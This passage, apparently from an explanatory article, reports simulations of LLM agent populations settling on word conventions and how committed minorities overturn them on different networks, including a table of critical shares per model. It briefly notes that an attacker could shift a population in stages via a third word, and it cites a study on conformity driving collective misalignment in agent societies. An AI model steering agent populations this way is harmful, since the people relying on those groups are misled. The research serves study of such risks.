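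The size of the hubs' advantage depends on who starts conversations. When links are drawn at random, a hub on the uneven network plays about 12.6 times as many games as an agent with four or five neighbours. If every agent started conversations equally often, the ratio would be about 4.9, and hubs should be less powerful.

### Are networks easier to overturn than mixed groups?

For most models, they are. The next table gives the median critical share when committed agents are placed at random. The strong word is the one that well-mixed groups prefer.

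| Model | Word to be replaced | Random regular, 4 neighbours | Fully connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | strong | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | weak | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | strong | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | weak | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | strong | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | weak | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | weak | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In five of the eight rows, the critical share rose steadily from the random regular network through the two power-law networks to full mixing. A small neighbourhood probably makes it easier for a new word to start spreading. If 13 per cent of agents are committed, about 8 per cent of agents with four neighbours have at least two committed neighbours. These agents hear the new word in half or more of their games, so they are likely to switch and then expose their other neighbours to it. In a well-mixed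 population, everyone hears the new word in only about 13 per cent of games at first.

Llama is the main exception. Its strong word was easier to replace in a mixed population than on any of the sparse networks. Its weak word was very easy to replace. For six of the nine pairs that Passaro and colleagues compared, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to replace it on the power-law networks. On the sparse networks, populations that began with everyone using "her" or "short" stopped using that word without any committed agents.

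QwQ is at the opposite extreme. For gay/straight, replacing one word required committed agents in 99.2 per cent of places in the mixed population, while replacing the other required 1.3 per cent. Medians hide such cases. Several medians for full mixing are near the 25 per cent found with people, but this does not mean that the models resist change as people do, because the same model can be almost impossible to move in one direction and very easy to move in the other.

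### How far the simulations reach

Agents in all these simulations choose between only two words, so their consensus times cannot be compared with the N^1.5 law. Having more words could also change how easily a population abandons a convention. Passaro and colleagues note that an attacker might then move a population from one word to another in stages, by way of a third.

The memory length was always five games. Longer memory left more letters in use among the 16 Gemini agents, and in the model of the human groups it raises the critical share. Neither result shows how the four policies would change with memory length. Testing that would require a new recording of each policy.

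A recorded policy also fixes the wording of the prompt, and the model has to answer before it gives a reason. Bin Tareaf found that the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention fell from 90 per cent to zero when the prompt described an agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a self-interested persona raised the share from zero to 100 per cent. When Flint and colleagues also let agents exchange short justifications, the preference for one word still grew with group size.

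The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's pull on an agent stayed the same or rose slightly, while the agent's built-in bias tended to fall, so a large group could more easily keep an option that its members disfavour. Flint and colleagues instead measured how often groups starting without a convention end on a given word. The 2026 results still suggest that the bias that makes large groups so predictable may be weaker in some newer models.

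None of the four networks is a ring, a grid or a set of loosely linked communities, which are the structures where regional conventions last longest in the classical model.
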